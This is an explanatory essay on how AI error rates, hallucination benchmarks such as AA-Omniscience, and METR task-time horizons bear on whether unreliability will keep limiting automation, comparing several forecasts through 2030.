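# Will fewer hallucinations and longer task horizons end unreliability as a brake on automation?

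## How unreliability holds back automation, and how AI errors are measured

AI models can now draft contracts, write software and prepare accounts. Much of what they produce is right, but their mistakes look a lot like correct work. Anyone who uses them has to find the mistakes, pay someone else to find them, or accept the consequences. When that costs more than the model saves, a person keeps doing the task. The automation lost in this way is the reliability brake. For example, a firm whose software enters nineteen out of twenty invoices correctly still needs its bookkeeper, because finding the wrong one means checking them all.

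*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by the AI company Anthropic in which more than 80,000 people raised unreliability more often than any other worry about AI. Unreliability matters most as a brake on automation for agents, AI models that use tools to work through a task over many steps with little or no human input. For example, while a chatbot only suggests flights, an agent searches for them, compares baggage rules, applies the discount code and pays, with nobody watching to catch a wrong date picked in the second step.

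### When delegating a task pays

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts using the same model to write the same one-page brief, with figures from three companies' filings. The brief takes ninety minutes to write by hand. One analyst checks the model's draft against the filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other accepts the draft because it looks good and finishes in six. Most of the difference is checking cost, the time and money spent finding out whether an AI's output is right. The two wrong figures left in the quicker brief are undetected errors, and somebody will act on them.

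Courts keep penalizing lawyers over false AI citations that could have been looked up in minutes. In November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland attorney for dishonesty about four AI-invented cases in a lawsuit, and for other violations, according to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026). A federal judge in New York ordered another lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered false AI citations, as Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports.

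All of this fits into one inequality. Let p be the AI's success rate and d the share of its errors that the check catches. Delegating pays when

AI cost + checking cost + (1 − p) × [d × redo cost + (1 − d) × loss from an undetected error] < human cost

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a similar analysis that also allows for errors by the person who redoes the task.

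A job might cost $100 when a person does it and $5 when an AI does it. Checking the AI's work costs $20 and catches nine errors in ten, and redoing a failed job costs the full $100. If an error that slips through costs $2,000, each failure costs 0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $2,000 = $290 on average. The AI and the check cost $25, which leaves $75 per job to cover failures. The tolerable failure rate is therefore 75/290, or about 26%, so the success rate p has to be at least about 74%. If an error that slips through costs $50,000 instead, each failure costs $5,090 on average, the tolerable failure rate drops to about 1.5%, and p has to be at least about 98.5%.

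How reliable an AI needs to be depends on the task. The same AI, succeeding 90% of the time, lowers the cost of the job with $2,000 at risk to $54 and raises the cost of the job with $50,000 at risk to $534.

| Loss from an undetected error | Success rate needed with the check | Success rate needed with no check | Success rate above which the check costs more than it saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | 32% | 52.5% | 78% |
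| $2,000 | 74% | 95% | 98.8% |
| $50,000 | 98.5% | 99.8% | 99.96% |

The last column matters because the check is most of the remaining cost. Even with a perfect model, the job costs $25 with a check and $5 without one. Lijo derives the same kind of threshold from search theory. If a defect takes five minutes to find on average, ten to fix and 600 to undo if it is missed, checking takes more time than it saves when the error rate is below about 0.85%. But nobody knows the error rate, p, in advance. To be 95% confident of being under that threshold, a user needs 352 audited drafts in a row without an error. By the same rule, the $2,000 job in the table requires roughly 250 clean audits and the $50,000 job about 6,700.

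Changing other terms in the inequality can partly substitute for a better model. If the check on the $50,000 job caught 99% of errors instead of 90%, the required success rate would fall from 98.5% to about 87.5%. If the check cost $95, no success rate would be high enough. And d can get worse as models get better, because people who trust a model check its work less carefully. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer checking AI drafts. When told that the drafter erred one-tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, instead of none. The test used one model under explicit instructions, so it provides little direct evidence about people.

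The human cost in the inequality may also be too low, because people make mistakes. If the person in the example makes the $50,000 error once in a hundred jobs and nobody catches it, that person costs $600 a job, and the AI needs a success rate of only about 90%.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did a version of this calculation for real work in *GDPval*. They collected tasks from 44 occupations and asked professionals to compare AI deliverables with human ones. On the 220 tasks they costed, the human version took an average of 404 minutes, worth $361, and reviewing an AI version took 109 minutes, worth $86. They assumed that the reviewer spots every inadequate deliverable and then does the job from scratch, which amounts to setting d at 1. On those numbers, an AI has to beat the human deliverable in a little over a quarter of comparisons to save time. GPT-4o won 12.5% of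 its comparisons and slowed the work to 0.87 times the unaided speed. GPT-5 won 39% and raised the speed to 1.12 times. If review and repair are left out, GPT-5 is 90 times as fast as the unaided human.

Both models are old now, but the review time is harder to reduce. Lijo calculates that with an expert spending 109 minutes reviewing each deliverable, even a flawless GPT-5 would have sped up the work by at most 3.6 times.

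Patwardhan and colleagues also concede that their calculation leaves out catastrophic mistakes. When other experts rated the deliverables on which GPT-5 had lost, they marked roughly 3% as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong in real use. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the same pattern in agents, where most failures are benign and a few are disastrous. The "loss" in the inequality is therefore an average, and a user can easily misjudge it. For example, if 97 errors cost $500 each and three cost $50,000 each, the average is about $2,000, but someone who has seen 50 errors has about a one-in-five chance of not having seen an expensive one.

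In Huang and colleagues' model, the worker's gain is proportional to the share of the work delegated, so the best choice is nearly always to delegate all of it or none. A small change in the AI, or in the worker's skill at spotting errors, can therefore flip the choice. An AI could improve at a task for a long time while nobody delegates it, until one more small improvement makes it worth delegating the whole task.

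### True statements, repeatable results, finished tasks

What p measures depends on what counts as a success, and people who argue about "reliability" often have different things in mind.

They may mean whether the model's statements are true. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that when researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of a colleague's PhD dissertation, it confidently gave three different answers, all wrong. The chatbot could have abstained, which means declining to answer or admitting to not knowing. In the break-even sum, an abstention works like an error caught at no cost, because a person has to do the job but nobody risks the $2,000.

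A hallucination rate, the share of responses that are hallucinations, also depends on whether abstentions count as responses. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was right on 24% of questions, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. The error rate fell from 75% to 26% across all questions, but only from 76% to 54% across the questions each model answered. The newer model got slightly fewer answers right, and its improvement came mainly from abstaining more often.

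Reliability can also mean consistency, or getting the same result each time. An expenses system is inconsistent if it approves a taxi receipt on Monday and rejects the identical receipt on Tuesday. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency of outcomes by running each task several times, taking the success rate r on that task, and averaging (2r − 1)² over all the tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time.

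Giving full marks for failing a task every time takes account of how predictable an agent's failures are, which average accuracy misses. Suppose an agent processes 80% of invoices correctly. If it handles eight kinds of invoice perfectly and always gets the other two wrong, a manager who has learned the pattern can send those two kinds to a person and stop checking the rest. If it fails one time in five on every kind, someone has to check every invoice. Real agents fall somewhere in between. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reports that on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and varied on the rest.

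For agents, though, reliability usually means finishing the task. METR measures this with the time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that an agent is predicted to complete with a given probability. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours has about an even chance of fixing a bug that would take a skilled programmer two hours, however long the agent itself takes. Its 80% horizon is shorter, and its 99% horizon is shorter still. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), is named for its main finding.

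### How errors compound over long tasks

A longer task gives an agent more chances to fail. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, and any failure is fatal, the agent completes a 100-step task with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the probability rises to about 90%. Engineers call this tenfold cut in the failure rate a "nine".

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) calculates that an agent whose steps each succeed with probability p can complete ln(s)/ln(p) steps with overall success rate s. For even odds of finishing, that gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. The gain of 0.9 percentage points would look trivial on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer. Compounding is usually cited as bad news about AI, but it is equally a reason to expect sudden gains from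 small improvements.

Many tasks don't divide neatly into steps, so researchers borrow the hazard rate from survival analysis. It is the chance of failing in the next unit of task length, given no failure so far. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant hazard rate fitted METR's early data reasonably well. Under a constant hazard rate, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. When the required success rate is already high, adding another nine to it, for example by going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the feasible task length by about ten.

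Ord has since changed position, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which agents become less likely to fail the further they get into a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, replies that success rates plotted against task length cannot show this. Some tasks are harder than others of the same length, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve as a falling hazard, even if the chance of failing at any moment stays constant within each task.

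The simple multiplication assumes that steps are independent and that nothing gets repaired, and neither assumption holds up well. When Zhao asked two openly available reasoning models for twice as many steps, they did worse on the same opening steps. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum and planted mistakes in the record of their earlier answers. The models made more new mistakes when more had been planted. These effects make long tasks harder than the multiplication suggests, but models that reason before answering did not show the effect of planted mistakes.

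Agents can become more reliable on long tasks by noticing and repairing their mistakes, even if they make just as many. If an agent fixes nine of every ten mistakes, steps that succeed 99% of the time effectively succeed 99.9% of the time, and its chance of completing the 100-step task rises from 37% to 90%. Some early evidence suggests that agents are getting better at this. Kwa and colleagues reviewed failed runs and attributed 12 of 31 by a 2023 version of GPT-4 to repeating an action that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 by the later o1. The samples are small, and o1 was failing at harder tasks. Repair also depends on some sign that a mistake has occurred. A crash shows that a program has a fault, but an invented court case with a plausible name can go undetected unless someone or something looks it up.

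How much unreliability holds back automation depends, among other things, on how often models fail and how well they recover, which better models change directly. It also depends on how much harm an undetected error does and how much evidence a careful person wants before they stop checking, which better models may not change. It is an open question whether unreliability will keep holding back automation or did so only with the models of 2023–2025.

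## Three views of how long the brake will last

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to outperform human experts within a few years, after which unreliability would do little to slow automation. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect automation to stay gradual, partly because a capable system can still be unreliable. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect that as AI does more of the work, the brake will shift to a shortage of people who can tell whether the work is right.

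### The brake is temporary

On this view, if agents get a task right half the time today, they will soon get it right nearly always. This assumes that the 50%, 80% and 99% time horizons all lengthen at the same pace. Under a constant hazard rate, the 99% horizon is 1/69 of the 50% horizon, so it reaches any given task length about six doublings later. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo put the doubling time at four months. At that pace, tasks that agents get right half the time in December 2026 would reach 80% success in six or seven months, 99% in about two years and 99.9% in just over three years, by early 2030.

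People were already disputing the premise in early 2026. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* reported that 50% horizons were growing about tenfold a year. Readers replied that the 80% horizon used to grow as fast as the 50% horizon but had recently grown more slowly, and one suggested that measurement noise had inflated the latest 50% figures. The post also predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer scale up reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) so quickly.

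Kokotajlo's own forecasts use the 80% horizon to estimate when there will be an "automated coder", an AI so good that a leading AI company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. In April Kokotajlo cut the estimated 80% horizon needed for an automated coder from three years of human work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had been so impressive. If the horizon doubles every four months, this brings the date about six months closer. Kokotajlo's median forecast was then mid-2028, and that of a colleague, Eli Lifland, was mid-2030.

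Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had raised a forecast because of the same model. In January 2026, when the best 50% horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast 24 hours by the end of the year. In February, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December. The 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had nearly run out of tasks hard enough for the model to fail. Still, of the 19 tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, including four reliably. A skeptic can point to the 15 tasks that it didn't solve reliably, while someone who thinks the brake is temporary may expect models to become reliable next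 on the ten that it solved only some of the time.

Cotra also argues that agents may not need year-long horizons to do year-long projects, because teams routinely split up a year's work, which nobody can usefully do with an hour of debugging. Cotra compares many big software projects to a school maths test with 100 questions that take 30 seconds each. If agents can consistently finish 80-hour tasks, some of them could manage a much larger project by dividing it among other agents and keeping the records that let them continue the work.

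The word "consistently" matters because errors compound across the pieces of a project as they do across steps. But if the managers can test each piece and send back the failures, even workers that succeed 80% of the time need only 1.25 attempts per piece on average. So the plan depends on agents being able to check each other's work. Kwa and colleagues found signs of self-correction in failed runs, which is modest evidence in the plan's favour. Cotra doubts that the plan will fully work, since dividing up a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

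By August the AI Futures Project was relying less on horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that nobody knows which horizon would amount to full coding automation, or whether any finite one would. They turned instead to AI companies' revenue and to how much AI speeds up those companies' engineers. METR then estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it historically had, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that had been under 4% in even their most aggressive forecast.

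They now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. By this they mean an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, and so be able to automate all white-collar work. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development much, although the forecasters want a pause.

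This calculation doesn't measure how often AI is wrong, but its definitions imply a level of reliability. No company would dismiss its researchers if it still needed them to catch the AI's errors, and an AI that beats experts at virtually everything can't make more serious mistakes than they do. Lifland and colleagues are in effect betting that faster research will fix unreliability along with AI's other limitations. If they are right, the brake could be nearly gone by the start of 2028, though the same odds leave a 35–65% chance that no such AI will exist by then.

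Their forecasts so far have erred in both directions. In 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. This autumn, progress was faster than the group had forecast.

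Someone can expect the brake to end soon and still think it is strong today. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030 but argues that a lack of basic learning abilities limits how much useful work current models do. In Patel's view, anyone who thinks a system like GPT-6 can already automate all white-collar work misunderstands what automating a job involves.

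### The brake is durable

Narayanan calls the problem the "capability-reliability gap". In a passage that Willison (2024) reposted, Narayanan describes a food delivery app that works only 80% of the time. The app can do the job, but a person has to stay involved. The methods that make a system reliable often depend on the application and differ from those that make a model more capable. A travel company, for example, might make its booking agent more reliable by capping what it can spend, blocking any purchase without a confirmed date and testing it on last year's complaints. A more capable model doesn't come with these measures, and another company would have to build its own. But Narayanan acknowledged as early as 2024 that the new reasoning models seemed more reliable, which suggests that capability and reliability overlap more than the phrase implies.

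The gap is part of a larger argument that Narayanan and Kapoor make in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they are not predicting that AI will change little. Their subject is how new abilities turn into economic change, and they argue that much has to happen between a laboratory result and a changed workplace. The pace of progress on benchmarks therefore neither proves nor refutes their argument. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warn that readers who accepted the idea because GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood it. Kapoor also worked on Rabanser and colleagues' measures of consistency.

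Each extra nine of reliability may also be harder to gain than the last. Engineers improve a system by studying its failures, which they see about once every ten runs at 90% success but only about once every thousand at 99.9%. The remaining failures also tend to be unusual, because engineers fix the common ones first. This argument is weak where a computer can run and grade a million trials overnight, but much stronger where each trial involves a real lawsuit or patient.

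Much real work is of the latter kind, and often nobody can tell afterwards whether it was done well. A program passes its tests or fails them, but a manager who turns down a job applicant rarely finds out whether that was a mistake. According to Catalini and colleagues, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add less than 0.53% to productivity over ten years because tasks that depend heavily on context and have no objective measure of success are hard for AI to learn.

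Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes a related point against the AI Futures Project. METR's finding concerns only AI research, so it provides no evidence that an AI that excels at AI research will quickly come to excel at everything else. People with longer forecasts have always doubted that step, since somebody still has to collect data from other fields. Tadepalli had earlier largely confirmed METR's findings and objects here only to what is inferred from them. The objection doesn't prove that progress in other fields will be slow. Tadepalli finds a bottleneck on "fuzzy" tasks plausible but admits to not having thought about it enough to join that debate.

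Gabriel Unger, an economist at Stanford, and Narayanan go further in *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026). They call some attempts to automate all human labour "deeply unpromising" on both technical and economic grounds. They accept that automation is sometimes good, but think AI could develop in several directions and that too much research goes into replacing people rather than helping them work together. Their argument is largely about what researchers should do, and less about what AI companies, which have strong reasons to prefer automation, will do.

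The best source for a forecast is Narayanan's July keynote to a machine learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). Narayanan predicts that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, and that future jobs will be radically different from today's. For 2027–2030, this implies that jobs will change a lot but their number will not suddenly collapse. This is harder to disprove than a dated forecast, but Narayanan does say that recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, could invalidate the framework. Lifland and colleagues believe that this has begun. The next year or two should show who is right about the laboratories, but not how quickly a breakthrough there would reach hospitals, courts and accounts departments.

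### The brake moves

Catalini and colleagues start from two costs that every task has, the cost of getting AI to do it and the cost of getting a person to verify the result. They write the second as

verification cost = w × t / S

where w is the price of an expert's time, t is how long the truth about the outcome takes to emerge, and S is the expert's stock of experience. A programmer learns of a compiler error in milliseconds. A venture capitalist may wait years to learn whether an investment was sound, and is on the hook for it all that time, even if reviewing the decision took an afternoon. Computing power makes AI cheaper, while experience accumulates only as fast as people can practise.

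A firm has reason to automate a task when AI does it for less than a person's wage. It has reason to verify the result when that costs less than the firm is willing to spend on checking. Sorting tasks by these two tests gives four zones:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

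Mathematical proofs and protein structures belong in the safe industrial zone, because people can confirm the answer without knowing how the AI reached it. Corporate strategy is heading for the runaway risk zone, because an AI can already write a persuasive five-year plan, but it takes about five years to find out whether the plan was good. Tasks move up the table as AI gets cheaper, but in the basic model, more computing power does not move them left.

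Catalini and colleagues expect firms to automate even in the right-hand column, without checking the AI's work, because their competitors will and because other people often pay for the mistakes. In the earlier example, an undetected error costs $50,000. If the firm bears only $200 of that and the AI is right 90% of the time, each job costs the firm $36 with the check and $25 without it. Unreliability then fails as a brake, because the firm saves $11 a job by dropping the check, while its customers or the public lose an average of $4,980 a job.

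Automation may also make checking scarcer. Junior staff become experts by doing routine work, and in the model the long-run stock of experience is proportional to how much routine work and simulated practice people do. If AI does half of the routine work and nobody gets simulated practice, the stock of experience eventually halves and, at the same wages, the cost of verification doubles. The experts who check AI output also help automate their own jobs, because their corrections make good training data.

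AI could check AI's work, but Catalini and colleagues argue that a checker built like the model it checks will share its blind spots. For example, if an AI makes errors in 5% of jobs and an independent checker misses one error in ten, errors get through in 0.5% of jobs. If the checker instead misses half of the errors because it would have made them too, plus a tenth of the rest, errors get through in 2.75%. The result depends heavily on how much the blind spots overlap, and Catalini and colleagues assume that the overlap is large rather than measuring it.

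The model also makes verification scarce partly by definition. Once a machine can do a piece of checking, as when software runs tests on other software, that piece counts as ordinary execution, so any verification that remains is human work. How much will remain in 2030 is an empirical question that the equations don't settle.

In February 2026 Catalini and colleagues predicted that AI able to combine knowledge across fields would transform the world economy within 12 to 24 months, or by early 2028. They expect firms to check samples of AI output instead of all of it, and the best experts to gather in a few large companies that insure AI's work. After that, they see two possibilities: a "hollow economy", in which measured output soars but much of it isn't what anyone wanted, or an "augmented economy", in which checking keeps up with AI's output.

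They concede that the hollow economy is avoidable. Better tools for inspecting what agents did and simulated practice for junior staff would help. Stricter liability would help too, but it could also put the brake back on automation. If the law made the firm in the example pay the full $50,000, the AI would cost it $534 a job even with the check, and the firm would go back to paying a person $100.

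### What they disagree about

Whether hallucination rates have a floor matters most in work where one false statement can be ruinous. If training can't get the rate below one in a thousand, a job that requires one in a million will still need a human checker, however long time horizons become. A model that abstains when it is unsure might get below that rate, but it would leave some of the work undone.

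The estimate of a two-year wait for 99% success assumes that horizons at high success thresholds grow as fast as the 50% horizon. If the 50% horizon doubled every four months and the 80% horizon only every six, then after two years the 50% horizon would be 64 times as long and the 80% horizon only 16 times. Agents would be attempting far longer tasks, but people could hand over fewer of them than the 50% horizon suggests.

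If failures are predictable, as in the earlier invoice example, a firm can automate part of the work without waiting for them to become rarer. Predictability matters particularly for Catalini and colleagues' argument, because it would make verification cheaper without more human expertise.

All the forecasts based on time horizons depend on benchmark results carrying over to real work. METR measured its horizons largely on software tasks, and Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons for real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than the extrapolations imply.

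The AI Futures Project disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about how long each extra nine of reliability will take, even if they agree about today's models. With a constant hazard rate and a four-month doubling time for task horizons, each nine takes about 13 months, so three more would take a little over three years. If each nine took twice as long as the one before, three more would take over seven years. An agent for some high-stakes job might then be ready in 2034 instead of 2030.

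Greater reliability may also add little to output. Huang and colleagues' all-or-nothing result suggests that any gains could come in jumps, and the slowest step limits how much gets produced. Catalini and colleagues point out that if AI does 99% of the execution, the remaining 1% of human oversight can still be that limit. An agent might prepare a thousand tax returns a day, but an accountant who must spend twelve minutes on each before signing it can finish only forty in an eight-hour day.

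## Are models making fewer false statements?

On most tests, newer models usually make fewer false statements than the ones they replace, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on the test's questions and scoring. A model that improves by knowing more can complete more of the work, whereas one that improves by declining to answer more often makes fewer undetected errors but hands work back to a person. Web search helps with facts that a model never learned or that changed after its training, but it also exposes the model to bad sources.

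### Short questions answered from memory

The simplest tests consist of single-fact questions that models must answer without search. SimpleQA has more than 4,000 such questions, which OpenAI chose because its GPT-4 models tended to get them wrong. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4o got about 38% of them right and 62% wrong. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, got about 63% right and 37% wrong. Neither model abstained much, so nearly all of the drop in wrong answers came from answering more questions correctly.

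The newer of the two small OpenAI models compared earlier improved in another way, by abstaining more. A firm that switched to it from the older one would have had far fewer errors to catch, but its staff would have had just as many questions left to answer.

Newer models have sometimes hallucinated more than their predecessors. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its new reasoning model, o3, hallucinated on 33% of the questions in PersonQA, a test about public figures, compared with 16% for its predecessor, o1. OpenAI said this was because o3 made more claims overall, and so made more right ones as well as more wrong ones. Its accuracy did rise, from 47% to 59%. But if all these figures are shares of all questions, that can't be the whole explanation, because o1 was wrong on about 25% of the questions it answered and o3 on about 36%.

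The result looked like evidence that training models to reason makes them less truthful. Four months later, OpenAI released GPT-5, which also reasons but made far fewer errors than o3 on requests like those ChatGPT users send. The reversal didn't last, but newer models have sometimes done worse than older ones since then, for much the same reason.

### How AA-Omniscience counts errors

The most detailed public record of the past year comes from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered them for difficulty by testing them on leading models, so error rates are much higher than they would be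 on everyday questions.

One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is right, "25" is partly right and "28.0" is wrong. Replying "I'm not certain" counts as abstaining. Models can't use search or any other tool, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

Jackson and colleagues calculate three scores from the results:

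accuracy = right / all questions

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + abstained)

index = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one. The share of all responses that are false is therefore the hallucination rate multiplied by (1 − accuracy).

This can reverse a comparison between two models. In May 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had 46.6% accuracy and a 35.9% hallucination rate. GLM-5.2, an open-weights model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had 25.1% accuracy and a 28.1% hallucination rate, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026). The second model seems to hallucinate less. Per 1,000 questions, the figures work out as follows:

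| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 466 | 251 |
| Wrong | 192 | 210 |
| Partly right or abstained | 342 | 539 |
| Hallucination rate | 192/534 = 36% | 210/749 = 28% |
| Wrong, as a share of all responses | 19% | 21% |
| Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers | 29% | 46% |

GLM-5.2 made slightly more false statements in total, and nearly half of its definite answers were false. Its hallucination rate is lower because it abstained on so many of the questions it couldn't answer.

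The rate can also rise when a model makes no more false statements than before. Suppose a model gets 50 questions in 100 right, gets 20 wrong and abstains on 30. Its hallucination rate is 20 out of 50, or 40%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it had abstained on, it gets 70 right, still gets 20 wrong and abstains on only 10, so its hallucination rate rises to 20 out of 30, or 67%.

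Readers often mistake the hallucination rate for the share of all answers that are false. When Google's Gemini 3 Flash got a 91% rate, TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* explained that this didn't mean 91% of its answers were false. With the 54% accuracy that Artificial Analysis later listed for the model, the share is about 42%, which is 91% of the 46% it didn't get right. The newsletter article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes the rate as wrong answers divided by total answers. That is impossible for a model with 54% accuracy and an 88% rate, because its right and wrong answers would add up to 142% of the total.

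The index avoids this problem but has its own weakness. A model that abstained on every question would score zero, which would have ranked it fourth of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues first tested. A wrong answer loses only as much as a right answer gains, so a model maximizes its expected score by answering whenever it has a better than 50% chance of being right, a threshold far too low for a lawyer citing a case.

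### What changed in a year

When the benchmark launched in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The table shows how some leading models have since done on the same version of the test. The shares of wrong answers and some of the hallucination rates are calculated from the published accuracy and index scores.

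| Model | Results from | Right | Wrong | Partly right or abstained | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | 55% | 22% | 23% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 47% | 19% | 34% | 36% |
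| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |

The best accuracy rose from 39% to 67% in ten months. Wrong answers also fell, but most of the drop had happened by the spring, and the most knowledgeable models have not made the fewest false statements.

Google's models show how much abstention can reduce false statements. Gemini 3 Pro had an 88% hallucination rate at release, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had almost the same accuracy, 55% against 56%, but its index was 33 instead of 16, according to Artificial Analysis. The share of wrong answers therefore fell from about 40% to 22%, because the newer model more often declined to answer questions it would have gotten wrong.

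By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model in April, according to Artificial Analysis, but more than a third of its responses were wrong. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* noted that it was less likely than comparable models to answer that it didn't know.

Anthropic's models then moved in the same direction. Artificial Analysis (2026) pointed out that Claude Fable 5 set a record for the index in June because it answered more questions correctly, not because it hallucinated less. Claude Opus 5 had a hallucination rate of 50%, 14 points higher than Opus 4.8, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* attributed the increase to the model answering more often when uncertain. Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of questions correctly, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, but its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Artificial Analysis (2026)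 found that these two changes cancelled out, so the index score stayed the same.

Fable 5.1 gave a definite answer to about 25 more questions in every 100 than Opus 4.8 did, getting roughly 20 more right and five more wrong. The extra answers help a student revising for a quiz, but they do more harm than good where a wrong answer is twenty times as harmful as an admission of ignorance. The comparison is slightly rough because Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced its grading models in August, though this barely changed most models' overall scores.

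### The latest scores

By the autumn, many of the questions had become too easy. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found the same problem across the field, with tests meant to last for years becoming obsolete in months. In October, Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, with 3,000 questions. It dropped the questions that most models could answer and those it had already published, added new ones and corrected others. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

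Most models score lower on the new version. Removing easy questions automatically reduces accuracy. It should affect the hallucination rate much less, because that rate's denominator excludes right answers, but the new questions could raise or lower the rate.

Claude Fable 5.2 is the most knowledgeable model on the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% accuracy and an index of 67. About 12% of its responses are therefore wrong, half the share for Fable 5.1 on the older, easier questions. Its hallucination rate is still about 57% because it attempts most of the questions it can't answer.

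Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. A year earlier, the lowest rate in the launch results was 26%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku, which got only 16% of questions right. At a 4% rate, at most about 4% of all Argon's responses can be false, however few questions it gets right.

A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model is useful. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third on the list at 8%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* shows that the lowest rate on the old version late in the year was 1%, for the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B. Argon certainly knows far more than these models. But versions of Fable 5.2 hold the top three places on the index, and the third scored 64, so Argon scored at most 64. With a 4% hallucination rate, that means its accuracy was at most about 66%, so it failed to give a fully right answer to at least a third of the questions.

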